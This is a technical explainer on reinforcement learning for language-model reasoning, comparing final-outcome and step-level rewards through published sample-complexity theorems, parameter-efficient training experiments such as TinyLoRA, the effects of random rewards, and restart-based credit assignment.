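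The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent on problems the original model can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of that model's ability. None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would give a different result.

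On long tasks, making each step more reliable can amount to a new ability. When the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the pass rate on a 10,000-step task rises from about 2 in 10⁴⁴ to 1 in 22,000. On a 1,000-step task, it rises from 1 in 23,000 to 37%. The original model could already perform every one of those steps, but it would almost certainly have failed the whole task in all of 256 attempts.

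## What has been proved about final rewards and episode length

Most of the measurements so far concern GRPO and similar methods, and a better algorithm might avoid much of their waste. Several theorems published since 2025 bound the number of episodes that even the best algorithm needs, which depends mainly on how the steps of a task combine into the final reward. If the final reward is the sum of separate contributions from each step, learning from it alone takes more episodes than learning from step-by-step rewards, but only by a factor that is a power of the episode length. If a single mistake ruins the result, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with episode length.

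### The formal setting

The theorems describe an episode as H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner chooses an action in its current state and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard version every step has its own reward, and the learner tries to maximize the average total. The learner sees every step's reward when given process rewards, but only the total when given final rewards. The theorems concern how many episodes it needs to find a policy whose average total is within ε of the best.

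An online learner runs its own episodes, but an offline learner gets a fixed set that another policy produced, so it can succeed only if those episodes contain the behaviour it should learn. Coverage measures whether they do. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the share of the best policy's episodes that contain the pair divided by the share of episodes in the data that contain it. The largest of these ratios is C, so a large C means poor coverage. If the best policy takes some action in a given state in half of its episodes, and the data contain that pair in one episode out of 20, C is at least 10.

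The same ratio for complete episodes can be much larger. Suppose an episode consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, the state is just the number of the current step, and the data come from random choices. The right choice at each step appears in half of the data, so C is 2. But any particular sequence of 30 choices appears only once in about a billion episodes, so the ratio for complete episodes is about a billion.

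### Recovering step rewards from totals

Researchers had tended to assume that learning from totals requires coverage of complete episodes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that coverage of single steps is enough when the rewards add up. Their method starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each of which gives a reward for every state and action. It picks the candidate that minimises

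sum over all episodes of (predicted step rewards added up − observed total)²

Suppose every episode has two steps, a choice between a and b followed by a choice between c and d. The data show total rewards of 0.7 for a and c, 0.5 for a and d, and 0.4 for b and c. Switching from c to d lowers the total by 0.2, so b and d must give 0.2, even though no episode in the data has that combination. The totals do not determine how the 0.7 is split between a and c, but the best policy is the same for any split.

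Errors in predicted rewards could do more harm in longer tasks. An error in an early reward may cancel an error in a later one, so the predicted totals still match the data. A new policy might combine the same beginning with a different ending, and the errors would no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues prove that this can happen only to a limited extent, because what follows a state depends only on that state. If the data often pass through a state, they contain many ways of reaching it, each followed by many ways of continuing. An error that differed from one beginning to another would therefore make some predicted totals differ from the data.

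If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of a policy is at most of the order of

√(H³ × C × log K / n)

where K is the number of candidate reward functions and n the number of episodes. Reaching an error of ε thus takes on the order of H³ × C × log K / ε² episodes, provided that the true reward function is among the candidates. The learner can then pass the recovered step rewards to any algorithm designed for process rewards.

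Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, the algorithms are probably the cause, because total rewards provide nearly as much of the information a learner needs. The example with 10,001 coin flips supports this conclusion, since least squares would identify the decisive coin after about 20 episodes, far fewer than the policy gradient needed.

### Learners that run their own episodes

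The regression method needs a fixed dataset. For online learning, Chen and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on outcome-based learning, gave an algorithm that considers every combination of step rewards and future values that fits the episodes so far. It acts on the combination with the highest predicted total reward. If the prediction is correct, the policy is good, and if not, new episodes reveal the error. To locate the error, the algorithm runs H episodes in each round. The new policy makes only the first choice in the first episode, the first two in the second, and so on, with a fixed reference policy making the remaining choices.

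The number of episodes again grows as H³/ε², about H times the known bound for a comparable algorithm with process rewards. It is also proportional to the task's coverability, the value of C that the best possible dataset would give for all the policies under consideration. Learning the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail no matter how many episodes are used, because a wrong reward estimate can keep the learner in a part of the task where its episodes never reveal the mistake.

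A simpler version works when each action leads to exactly one next state, as when a language model adds a token to a text. It only has to estimate the future reward at each point, choosing estimates so that the step rewards they imply add up to the observed total. These results are about the number of episodes needed, not the amount of computation, and Chen and colleagues describe the optimisation in the general algorithm as computationally inefficient.

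The same paper shows that even a two-step task can be very hard to learn from a final reward. The task's rewards depend on a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. With a separate reward for each step, a learner needs about d²/ε² episodes. With only the sum of the rewards, it needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even though the episode length stays at two steps. This is because the problem becomes as hard as one in which the reward is the same for almost every action and rises only close to the hidden direction. The result is consistent with the general bound, since the task's coverability must also be exponentially large.

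### The price of one label when rewards add up

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined more exactly how many episodes are needed with final labels. In their setting, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so the total can be as large as H, and ε is an error on that larger scale. With good coverage, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, and they prove that no offline algorithm can do better in general. For step labels, they cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε².

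Much of this growth occurs because a fixed error ε is a smaller share of the maximum reward, H, in longer tasks. If δ is that share, then ε = δH, and the two expressions become H²/δ² for final labels and H/δ² for step labels. For a fixed δ, a task twice as long needs four times as many episodes with final labels and at least twice as many with step labels.

Ren and Xie's hard example is a chain of H two-way choices, with one better option at each step. The learner knows exactly how the steps follow one another, and random data cover both options well, so the difficulty comes only from the label. The label is all or nothing, with a chance of success that rises in proportion to the number of good choices. Suppose there are 100 steps, and the chance of success rises from 25% with no good choices to 75% with 100. Each good choice then adds half a percentage point. To detect such a small effect,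 the learner has to average over a great many episodes:

| What the learner sees | Episodes until the effect of one choice equals the typical error |
|---|---|
| A pass or fail for every step | about 3 |
| The number of steps passed | about 400 |
| One pass or fail for the episode | about 40,000 |

With H steps, the last two figures are about 4H and 4H². Adding up the step results multiplies the figure by roughly H, and reducing the sum to a single random pass or fail multiplies it by roughly H again. The table is for the case where each step's own pass or fail is also random, with a 75% chance of passing after a good choice and 25% after a bad one.

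The general comparison between H⁴ and H³ is less precise than it looks. It compares two lower bounds, and the one for step labels does not show that H³/ε² episodes are enough. Ren and Xie also ignore logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Their hard example has 2ᴴ candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to H. The upper and lower bounds for final labels could therefore differ by about a factor of H.

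The learner may see only which of two episodes someone preferred, rather than a numerical total for each. Ren and Xie's bound for this case keeps the same leading power of H, but it contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. If that range grows with the length of the task, the bound is no longer a power of H.

### When every step has to be right

Many reasoning tasks do not reward partial success. Ren and Xie model them as a combination lock with H two-way choices, where the label is 1 if every choice is right and 0 otherwise. They prove that an offline learner with random data needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. For 30 steps, 268 million episodes are too few to guarantee an average success rate above 87.5% on every such lock. With a label for each step, a single episode would reveal the whole combination, because each wrong choice also identifies the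 right one.

An online learner would hardly do better, since it would need about 540 million attempts on average to find the right combination.

The main difficulty with final rewards is the wait for the first few successes. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a model that starts with a 50% chance of getting each of H steps right and improves at all steps whenever a complete answer is correct. Even so, training with final rewards takes on the order of 2ᴴ attempts. If a process reward also gives a reward of 1 to the correct beginning of a failed answer, training takes at most about (H/η) × ln(H/ε) attempts, where η is the size of each update and ε is the remaining failure rate. For 20 steps, η = 0.1 and a failure rate of 10%, training takes at most about 1,100 attempts with process rewards and about 1.7 million with final rewards, including about a million to reach the first success.

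Other ways of combining step rewards can also hide what happened in an episode. In one of Ren and Xie's examples, the total counts rewards only up to and including the first that is zero or negative. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then give the same total as ten rewards of 0.1, although the first episode failed at the third step and the second made steady progress.

### From episodes to tokens

The theorems count episodes, but a longer episode also contains more tokens. If each step takes a fixed number of tokens, the total number of tokens grows with one more factor of H:

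| Task and label | Episodes | Tokens | Effect on tokens of going from 20 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards add up, step labels | at least H³/ε² | at least H⁴/ε² | × 16 |
| Rewards add up, final label | H⁴/ε² | H⁵/ε² | × 32 |
| Every step must be right, final label | 2ᴴ | H × 2ᴴ | × 2 million |

For a fixed error as a share of the maximum reward, the first two factors are 4 and 8. Doubling the length of an episode with irrelevant tokens made policy-gradient training take about four times as much computation. The growth is steeper in Ren and Xie's chain because each added step also reduces every other step's influence on the result. None of these figures include the extra computation that attention needs as episodes get longer.

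The formulas describe how the number of episodes needed grows with episode length, but they are of little use for predicting the size of a training run. With the constant from Ren and Xie's proof, their lower bound for 100-step episodes and an error of 10% is about one episode. The proof also applies only to much smaller errors.

### Which process rewards are safe

Process rewards can avoid the need for exponentially many samples, but they can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. A common way to score a step is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it succeeds. This estimates the expected future reward after the step, known as its Q-value. Subtracting the expected reward before the step gives the step's advantage, which is the same quantity as a token's credit. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can safely use the advantages of any policy, even a weak one,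 as process rewards, whereas using Q-values can make a worse policy look best.

The counterexample has two steps. The first choice leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. In b, the better action earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. In c, the better action earns 2/3 and the worse one earns 1/2. The policy that supplies the scores chooses b at the first step and always takes the worse action at the second.

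| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then its better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c, then its better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that adds up Q-values chooses c and loses a third of the possible reward. The Q-value of the first step already includes the reward expected at the second step, so the sum counts part of that reward twice. Advantages count only the change in expected reward at each step. On average, they add up to the total reward minus the scoring policy's expected reward, which is the same for every route, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. Adding up Q-values can also encourage padding, because each extra step with a good chance of success raises the sum.

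A safe process reward may still provide almost no signal. In the lock with 30 choices, the right first choice raises a random policy's chance of success from about one in a billion to two in a billion, a difference too small to measure by running the policy a few times. The safety proof also allows for errors in the estimated advantages, but their effect grows as H increases and coverage gets worse. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves a related limit for systems that use step scores to search for answers after training. The search can take exponentially long unless the scores are nearly consistent, meaning the score of a partial answer closely matches the scores of its likely continuations.

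### What coverage means for a language model

In Ren and Xie's examples, the state is only the step number, so random data cover every step well. A language model's state is the whole text so far, because its next token can depend on everything before it. The last state contains the entire answer, so coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of complete answers, as Jia and colleagues point out.

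This can make C enormous. Suppose an answer contains 200 real decisions, and a better model chooses the right option with probability 0.9 each time, while the model that wrote the data chose it with probability 0.6. For an answer with every decision right, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 1.5²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵. With 20 decisions, it would be about 3,300. The theorems still hold, but a bound that contains a number as large as 10³⁵ is useless.

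Treating the whole text as the state also removes the formal difference between final rewards and step rewards. The verdict becomes the reward for the last step, and every earlier step has a reward of 0. The learner gets no information from these step rewards beyond the verdict itself. Useful process rewards for language models therefore need another source of information, such as extra attempts started from the middle of an answer or a judge who can recognise a mistake.

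A different comparison policy gives a more hopeful result for pass-or-fail tasks. This policy writes only the original model's right answers, in the same relative proportions, so it always succeeds. If the original model's pass rate is p, the new policy gives each right answer 1/p times its old probability, so C is 1/p regardless of answer length. For example, a pass rate of 0.25 gives a C of 4. In the lock with random choices, p is 2⁻ᴴ, so C is 2ᴴ, which agrees with the exponential lower bound.

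Pretraining can thus supply the coverage that the theorems assume if it makes correct answers likely enough, but none of the three main theoretical papers measures whether it does. The repeated-attempt tests offer some evidence. Even before reinforcement learning, one model could solve nearly all the MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts, so C was probably no more than a few hundred for most of them. For a problem that a model solves once in a billion attempts, the same reasoning gives a C of a billion.

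Ren and Xie's analysis of tasks in which every step must succeed also suggests that difficulty depends on the starting model. One of their two measures of difficulty is at most 1/v², where v is the smallest chance of completing the remaining steps from any point. With 100 steps left, this limit is about 7.5 if accuracy per step is 99% (v is about 0.37), and about 10⁶⁰ if accuracy is 50%.

The definition of C is also stricter than it needs to be, because it treats two partial solutions as unrelated states if they differ by a single word, even when both have reached the same equation. Ren and Xie note that one could count only the differences that the candidate functions can detect. A model that recognises the same equation in different wordings would then need much less data, though proving this for a language model would require knowing which differences it ignores.

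### Worst cases and typical tasks

The lower bounds hold because, for any given algorithm, each family of tasks contains at least one hard task. The lock is an extreme case because 29 right choices out of 30 earn the same reward as none, and learning to open one lock doesn't help with the next. Maths problems usually have many correct solutions, and a model can often repair a mistake or reuse a method from another problem. None of these theorems shows that a typical reasoning task needs exponentially many episodes.

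In one experiment with small models, process rewards did moderately better than final rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that accuracy on 1,319 primary-school maths problems rose from 33.1% before training to 53.8% with final rewards and 63.7% with process rewards. A reward that was 90% final and 10% process led to only 49.3%, less than final rewards alone, so chance or the training settings may explain part of these differences. The problems also take only a few steps, so the experiment doesn't show how the gap would grow on longer tasks.

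## Why reinforcement learning can still improve a model quickly

The reward for each answer carries at most one bit, so a short training run gives a model very little information. The Stanford course project on maths problems used 1,600 right-or-wrong verdicts, which would fit into 200 bytes, yet the model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52%. Alibaba's software agent gained six percentage points in 48 updates. One likely reason is that a pretrained model often needs only a small correction. Researchers have tested how small the correction can be by limiting the number of parameters that training can change.

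### Training with very few parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trainable adapter to each of the model's weight matrices, and the rank sets the adapter's size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter for it is the product of one column and one row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems. Training only rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. But in supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full training, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

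The lab had expected this result because the maths run supplied at most 320,000 bits, and even R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million. The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could store 6 million bits, 19 times the maths run's maximum. The experiment is therefore consistent with the estimate but does not test it closely, because the adapter could also have stored ten times as much information. Extra capacity can also do harm. *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes.

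Morris and colleagues went much smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W, it prepares a fixed change D, which is a random mix of the strongest patterns already in W. In the simplest version, training adjusts only a number v that sets how strongly to apply the change:

new matrix = W + v × D

Many matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have 13 trainable numbers, or even just one. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, in per cent:

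| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Training all 7.6 billion of a model's parameters with reinforcement learning raised its average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training just 13 parameters raised the score to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of that gain. Supervised fine-tuning had to train 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning.

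The improvement on GSM8K is probably smaller than the 76% starting point suggests. In the comparison on six tests, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, according to another team's evaluation, and training 13 parameters raises that to only 91.8%. A different prompt or answer format may account for much of the jump from 76% to 91%.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested similar adapters on ten models. Training four parameters raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model by 6.9 percentage points, while training an ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models of similar size, training four or fewer parameters raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Those models initially solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems, so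 at least 90% of their groups of four answers earned identical rewards and gave GRPO no training signal.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that adapters of any size brought little improvement to the instruction-tuned Qwen model that Morris and colleagues had used. Kulkarni's team limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about a third of the limit in the six-test experiment, which may partly explain the disagreement.

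### What a 26-byte update proves

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone who has the original model and the fixed changes can rebuild the improved model from those 208 bits, so the improvement needs no more information than that. A short message can have a large effect when the recipient already has most of what is needed. For example, one bit can select between two programs of any length.

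The size of the update doesn't show how much information training used to find it. The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each, so the verifier graded 90,000 answers, more than 400 for every bit in the final update. The update's size also doesn't show that ordinary training makes an equally simple change when it can adjust every parameter.

A small update does provide some protection against memorising the training problems. If b bits describe the update and the model trained on n problems, a standard theorem gives a limit on how far accuracy on new problems of the same kind can fall below accuracy on the training problems. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most

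√((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, it gives far more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain such guarantees. The simple formula also assumes that the original model had not seen the problems during pretraining.

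Changing a single number, the sampling temperature, can greatly change a model's accuracy without further training. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, but at temperature zero they always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In measurements by Kulkarni and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 64.9% on GSM8K with random sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, the scores were 43.5% and 64.0%.

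Much of the gain from a tiny adapter may come from picking unlikely tokens less often. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained four parameters with GRPO on the MATH training problems, sampled accuracy rose by 8.4 points on GSM8K and 7.5 on MATH-500, while greedy accuracy fell by 1.1 and 0.1 points, respectively. Larger adapters can do more. The one with 81 million parameters brought sampled accuracy on MATH-500 to about 72%, well above the untrained model's greedy score.

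With so few parameters, training doesn't need policy gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation, which tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. This method doesn't assign credit to individual tokens. With four parameters, it raised sampled accuracy on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, and used about 30% of the computation. The advantage disappeared with larger adapters, because the number of possible settings grows too quickly to search this way.

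### Bits about success and bits about wording

A demonstration carries more bits than a final reward, but most of them concern its wording. Suppose a demonstration has 400 tokens and carries one bit per token. If the model's pass rate on the problem is 0.25, only −log₂ 0.25 = 2 of the 400 bits concern getting the problem right. The other 398 determine which of the many correct solutions the demonstrator wrote. The loss function weights all 400 bits equally, so most of the training goes into copying the demonstrator's choices.

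Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why supervised fine-tuning does badly with tiny adapters. If the demonstrator writes "we obtain" where the model would write "so", every demonstration makes "we obtain" more likely, and these changes add up. In reinforcement learning, the model writes "so" in both right and wrong answers. The word becomes more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, so over many answers the changes roughly cancel. For choices that affect the result, the changes keep going in the same direction.

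Each policy-gradient update still contains noise from irrelevant choices. In the coin-flip example, this noise made up 99% of the squared length of an update based on 100 episodes. The noise is random, so it shrinks as training averages over more answers, whereas a demonstrator's habits are consistent and remain no matter how many demonstrations the model sees. Reinforcement learning therefore needs many answers to each problem but little capacity to store what it learns.

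The 13-parameter experiment is only indirect evidence for this explanation. The supervised version used solutions that the model had not written, so the result could reflect some other property of those solutions. A more direct test would train the model on its own solutions with both methods.

The same reasoning may explain why reinforcement learning tends to damage other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model with a pass rate of 0.25 learned to write only its own right answers, in their original proportions, its divergence from the old model would be 2 bits. If it learned to reproduce the 400-token demonstration exactly, the divergence would be 400 bits. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises several studies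 consistent with this explanation. In these studies, better retention of old abilities is associated with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and reinforcement learning changes fewer parameters. Supervised updates for different tasks also overlap heavily, which could make one task interfere more with another, while reinforcement learning updates point in nearly unrelated directions.

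### How much the pretrained model contributes

A random reward carries no information about correctness, so any gain from it must come from something else. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

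Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve Qwen's maths. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on how far a batch can move the model favours tokens that are already likely. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. Random rewards could then strengthen the model's existing habits, including a style of reasoning in code that helps Qwen with maths. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains, and attribute them to the strength of the original model.

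Memorised test problems may also explain some quick improvements. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also examined LiveMathBench and found no such memorisation there. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests the model had learned to present its answers in the expected format.

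New problems give a clearer result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with freshly generated arithmetic problems, in which correct rewards produced lasting gains and random or incorrect ones did not. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on newly generated counting problems. Each one gives a range of whole numbers, filters and transforms them, and asks for a result such as their sum. The table shows the accuracy on new problems in per cent after 300 GRPO updates:

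| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Random | 47.7 | not given |
| 1 for any clearly stated answer | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| 1 for a correct answer | 74.3 to 78.8 | 70.1 to 77.1 |

The ranges in the last row cover three sets of training problems. Rewarding any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, produced at least half of the gain in sampled accuracy. But only the reward for correct answers raised greedy accuracy, so the model learned something about the task from the verdicts, beyond how to present an answer. The results for the two control rewards each come from a single run.

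Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that the original model already contains nearly everything that reinforcement learning brings out. They had three original models write answers and compared each one's most likely token at every position with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. One model had two trained versions, so there were four pairs. The models in each pair differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the original model's top five and was typically its second choice.

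They then replaced the original model's token wherever the two models disagreed, and the accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. It had to match, because with greedy decoding this procedure writes out the trained model's answer. The small number of replacements is more informative, but it doesn't show that the original model could have found these answers by itself. If an answer depends on 100 tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.2, that model would produce all 100 about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

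Akgül and colleagues' other experiment is stronger evidence that a good pretrained model needs few right-or-wrong rewards. The original model wrote 20 answers to each of 150 problems. They kept the 50 problems with both right and wrong answers and trained an adapter on those 1,000 answers, using only the tokens about which the model had been uncertain. They generated no new answers during training. Averaged over six maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two public versions of the same model that other teams had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%.

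All this took 3,000 verdicts, which carry at most 3,000 bits, and about $5 of computation. Akgül and colleagues estimate that the two ordinary runs cost $600 and $6,300. The difference suggests that much of their cost came from how they used the rewards. The comparison is less conclusive about memorisation because it relies mainly on Qwen models and older tests.

### Training on a model's own right answers

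If most of the information in a demonstration concerns someone else's wording, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers should avoid the problem. The first update has the same average direction as a basic policy gradient without a baseline, because fine-tuning gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a weight of 0, which match the rewards.

Chaudhry compared the two methods on the counting problems, with 19,200 answers to 100 problems for each. For fine-tuning, the original model wrote all the answers before training began, and training made several passes through the right ones. For GRPO, the current model wrote 64 new answers before each update. Greedy accuracy on new problems, in per cent, was as follows:

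| Training problems | Fine-tuning on right answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Easy, medium and hard | 69.6 | 78.8 |

The original model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning it on its own right answers hardly helped. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning on each set of problems and only one for GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where training on the mixed set raised accuracy from 29% to 58%. Only 595 of the 7,961 right answers used for fine-tuning on that set were to hard problems, because the original model rarely solved them. Limiting the number of answers per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and GRPO.

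Part of GRPO's advantage comes from training on new answers from the current model. As the model improves, the original model's answers increasingly cover what it can already do, and repeated passes through them teach it their exact wording. Chaudhry repeated the fine-tuning in three rounds on 73 selected problems, with new answers from the improved model each time, and accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. GRPO reached 77.8% on the same problems, so the three rounds closed about 30% of the gap.

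Wrong answers also help training. When Akgül and colleagues repeated their training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.8% to 39.8%. It rose to 50.2% when training also made the choices in wrong answers less likely. The original model wrote all the answers in both versions, so the difference cannot come from new answers.

Chaudhry describes two studies from 2025 that found much smaller gaps, with training on filtered answers coming close to GRPO. Both sampled new answers from the current model at every iteration, and one used about 860,000 problems. The claim that self-training does worse is therefore well supported when a model reuses a fixed set of its own correct answers, but doubtful when it keeps generating new ones, which also makes the two methods very similar.

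### When demonstrations work better

Training on demonstrations can also beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model descriptions of faulty AI training jobs. The model had to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings, and a program gave partial credit for each part.

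In a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen GRPO updates from the same starting point left it at 0.314. Sagtani and Garg then ran a longer experiment, with two passes through the demonstrations and 60 GRPO updates:

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
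| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

After the demonstrations, GRPO added 0.22 percentage points on hard tasks, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 points on tasks in unfamiliar forms. Its 60 updates used 7,680 answers, more than four times as many as the Stanford project used, so a shortage of rewards alone doesn't explain the result.

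The answer format probably made the demonstrations more effective. Each answer was a short structured record of faults, numbers and settings, with little freedom in wording, so a much larger share of its information was about the task than in a long written solution. The demonstrations also had no errors and came from the same program that generated the test tasks.

After the demonstrations, GRPO had little left to learn from. The model still fell short of a perfect score on 160 of the 200 hard tasks, but on 95 of those, its three attempts all earned the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from identical scores. The model seemed to be making the same mistakes every time. Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their small model, low learning rate and short runs leave open whether longer training would have done better.

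*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports the opposite result on programs that must pass a proof checker. Supervised fine-tuning on finished reference proofs left the model worse than before training. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward brought its success rate to 75.2% on repairing the annotations that the proof relies on and to 71.0% on writing code. According to the paper, this is because a finished proof doesn't show what to try when the current attempt fails, whereas the model constantly faces that situation in its own attempts.

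Demonstrations work better than reinforcement learning when a model almost never succeeds, or when it keeps making the same mistake and someone can show it the right answer. This is why companies often use demonstrations or mid-training before reinforcement learning. Demonstrations work best when there are few acceptable ways to write the answer. Reinforcement learning works better when the model succeeds some of the time, a program can reliably check the result, and there are many good ways to reach it. It also suits tasks in which the model has to recover from its own mistakes, because demonstrations of finished work don't include those mistakes or how to fix them. Before training, developers can estimate whether GRPO will get a useful signal by sampling several answers to each task and counting the tasks on which the scores differ.

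## Ways to get more signal from each episode

When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even though one may have a single mistake in its last line and another may be nonsense from the start. Developers can drop such problems or try to get more signal from the answers. Some methods score intermediate steps, some divide the final reward more accurately among the steps, and some give the model a target for every token.

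### Human labels for each step

A process reward model reads a partly finished solution and scores its latest step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model on maths solutions in which people had labelled the individual steps. If each label is either "right" or "wrong", 20 labelled steps can provide up to 20 bits, compared with at most one bit from a right-or-wrong final reward. The labels also add information that an answer key lacks, for example that most of the algebra in a failed solution was correct.

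The main drawback of labelling steps by hand is the labour. Few people can judge a late step in an olympiad proof, and they have to read everything before it first. The model's solutions also change as it improves, so old labels gradually cover fewer of its current mistakes.

### Restarting from a partial answer

A program can estimate the value of a step without human labels by giving the model its own partial answer, letting it finish several times, and counting how often the verifier accepts the result. The share of accepted results estimates the chance of success from that point, and subtracting it from the share at a later point gives the advantage of the steps in between. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds this method into PPO.

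Answer C to the square-root problem found the right quadratic equation but then wrongly added both roots. Suppose it reached the quadratic by token 8,000 and added the roots by token 10,000. The program restarts the model eight times from each point. Six of the eight continuations from token 8,000 succeed, and none of the eight from token 10,000 do. The group of four answers already gave an estimate of 0.25 for the chance of success at the start.

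| Part of answer C | Chance of success before and after | Advantage from restarts | Advantage from the final reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 8,000, finding the quadratic | 0.25, then 0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Tokens 8,001 to 10,000, adding the roots | 0.75, then 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Tokens 10,001 to 14,000 | 0, then 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The error must lie in the middle part. If both points were equally good, all six successes would come from the first only about 0.35% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The update now reinforces the algebra, penalises the mistake, and ignores the 4,000 tokens that came after it.

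Small effects are much harder to find. If the chance of success is near one half at both points, the estimated difference between them has a typical error of 0.25 with eight restarts from each. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes 200 restarts from each point. But training can tolerate noisy estimates because the errors average out over many answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that even with one restart per point, the average update points in the right direction.

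If every continuation in the example ends at token 14,000, the restarts add up to 80,000 tokens, almost six times the length of the original answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that, in general, the number of continuations is the number of restarts per point times the number of points. With nine restarts from each of nine evenly spaced points, a 10,000-token answer needs 81 continuations and about 405,000 extra tokens. The same computation could generate 40 more ordinary episodes, so the restarts are worthwhile only if they improve the update more than those episodes would.

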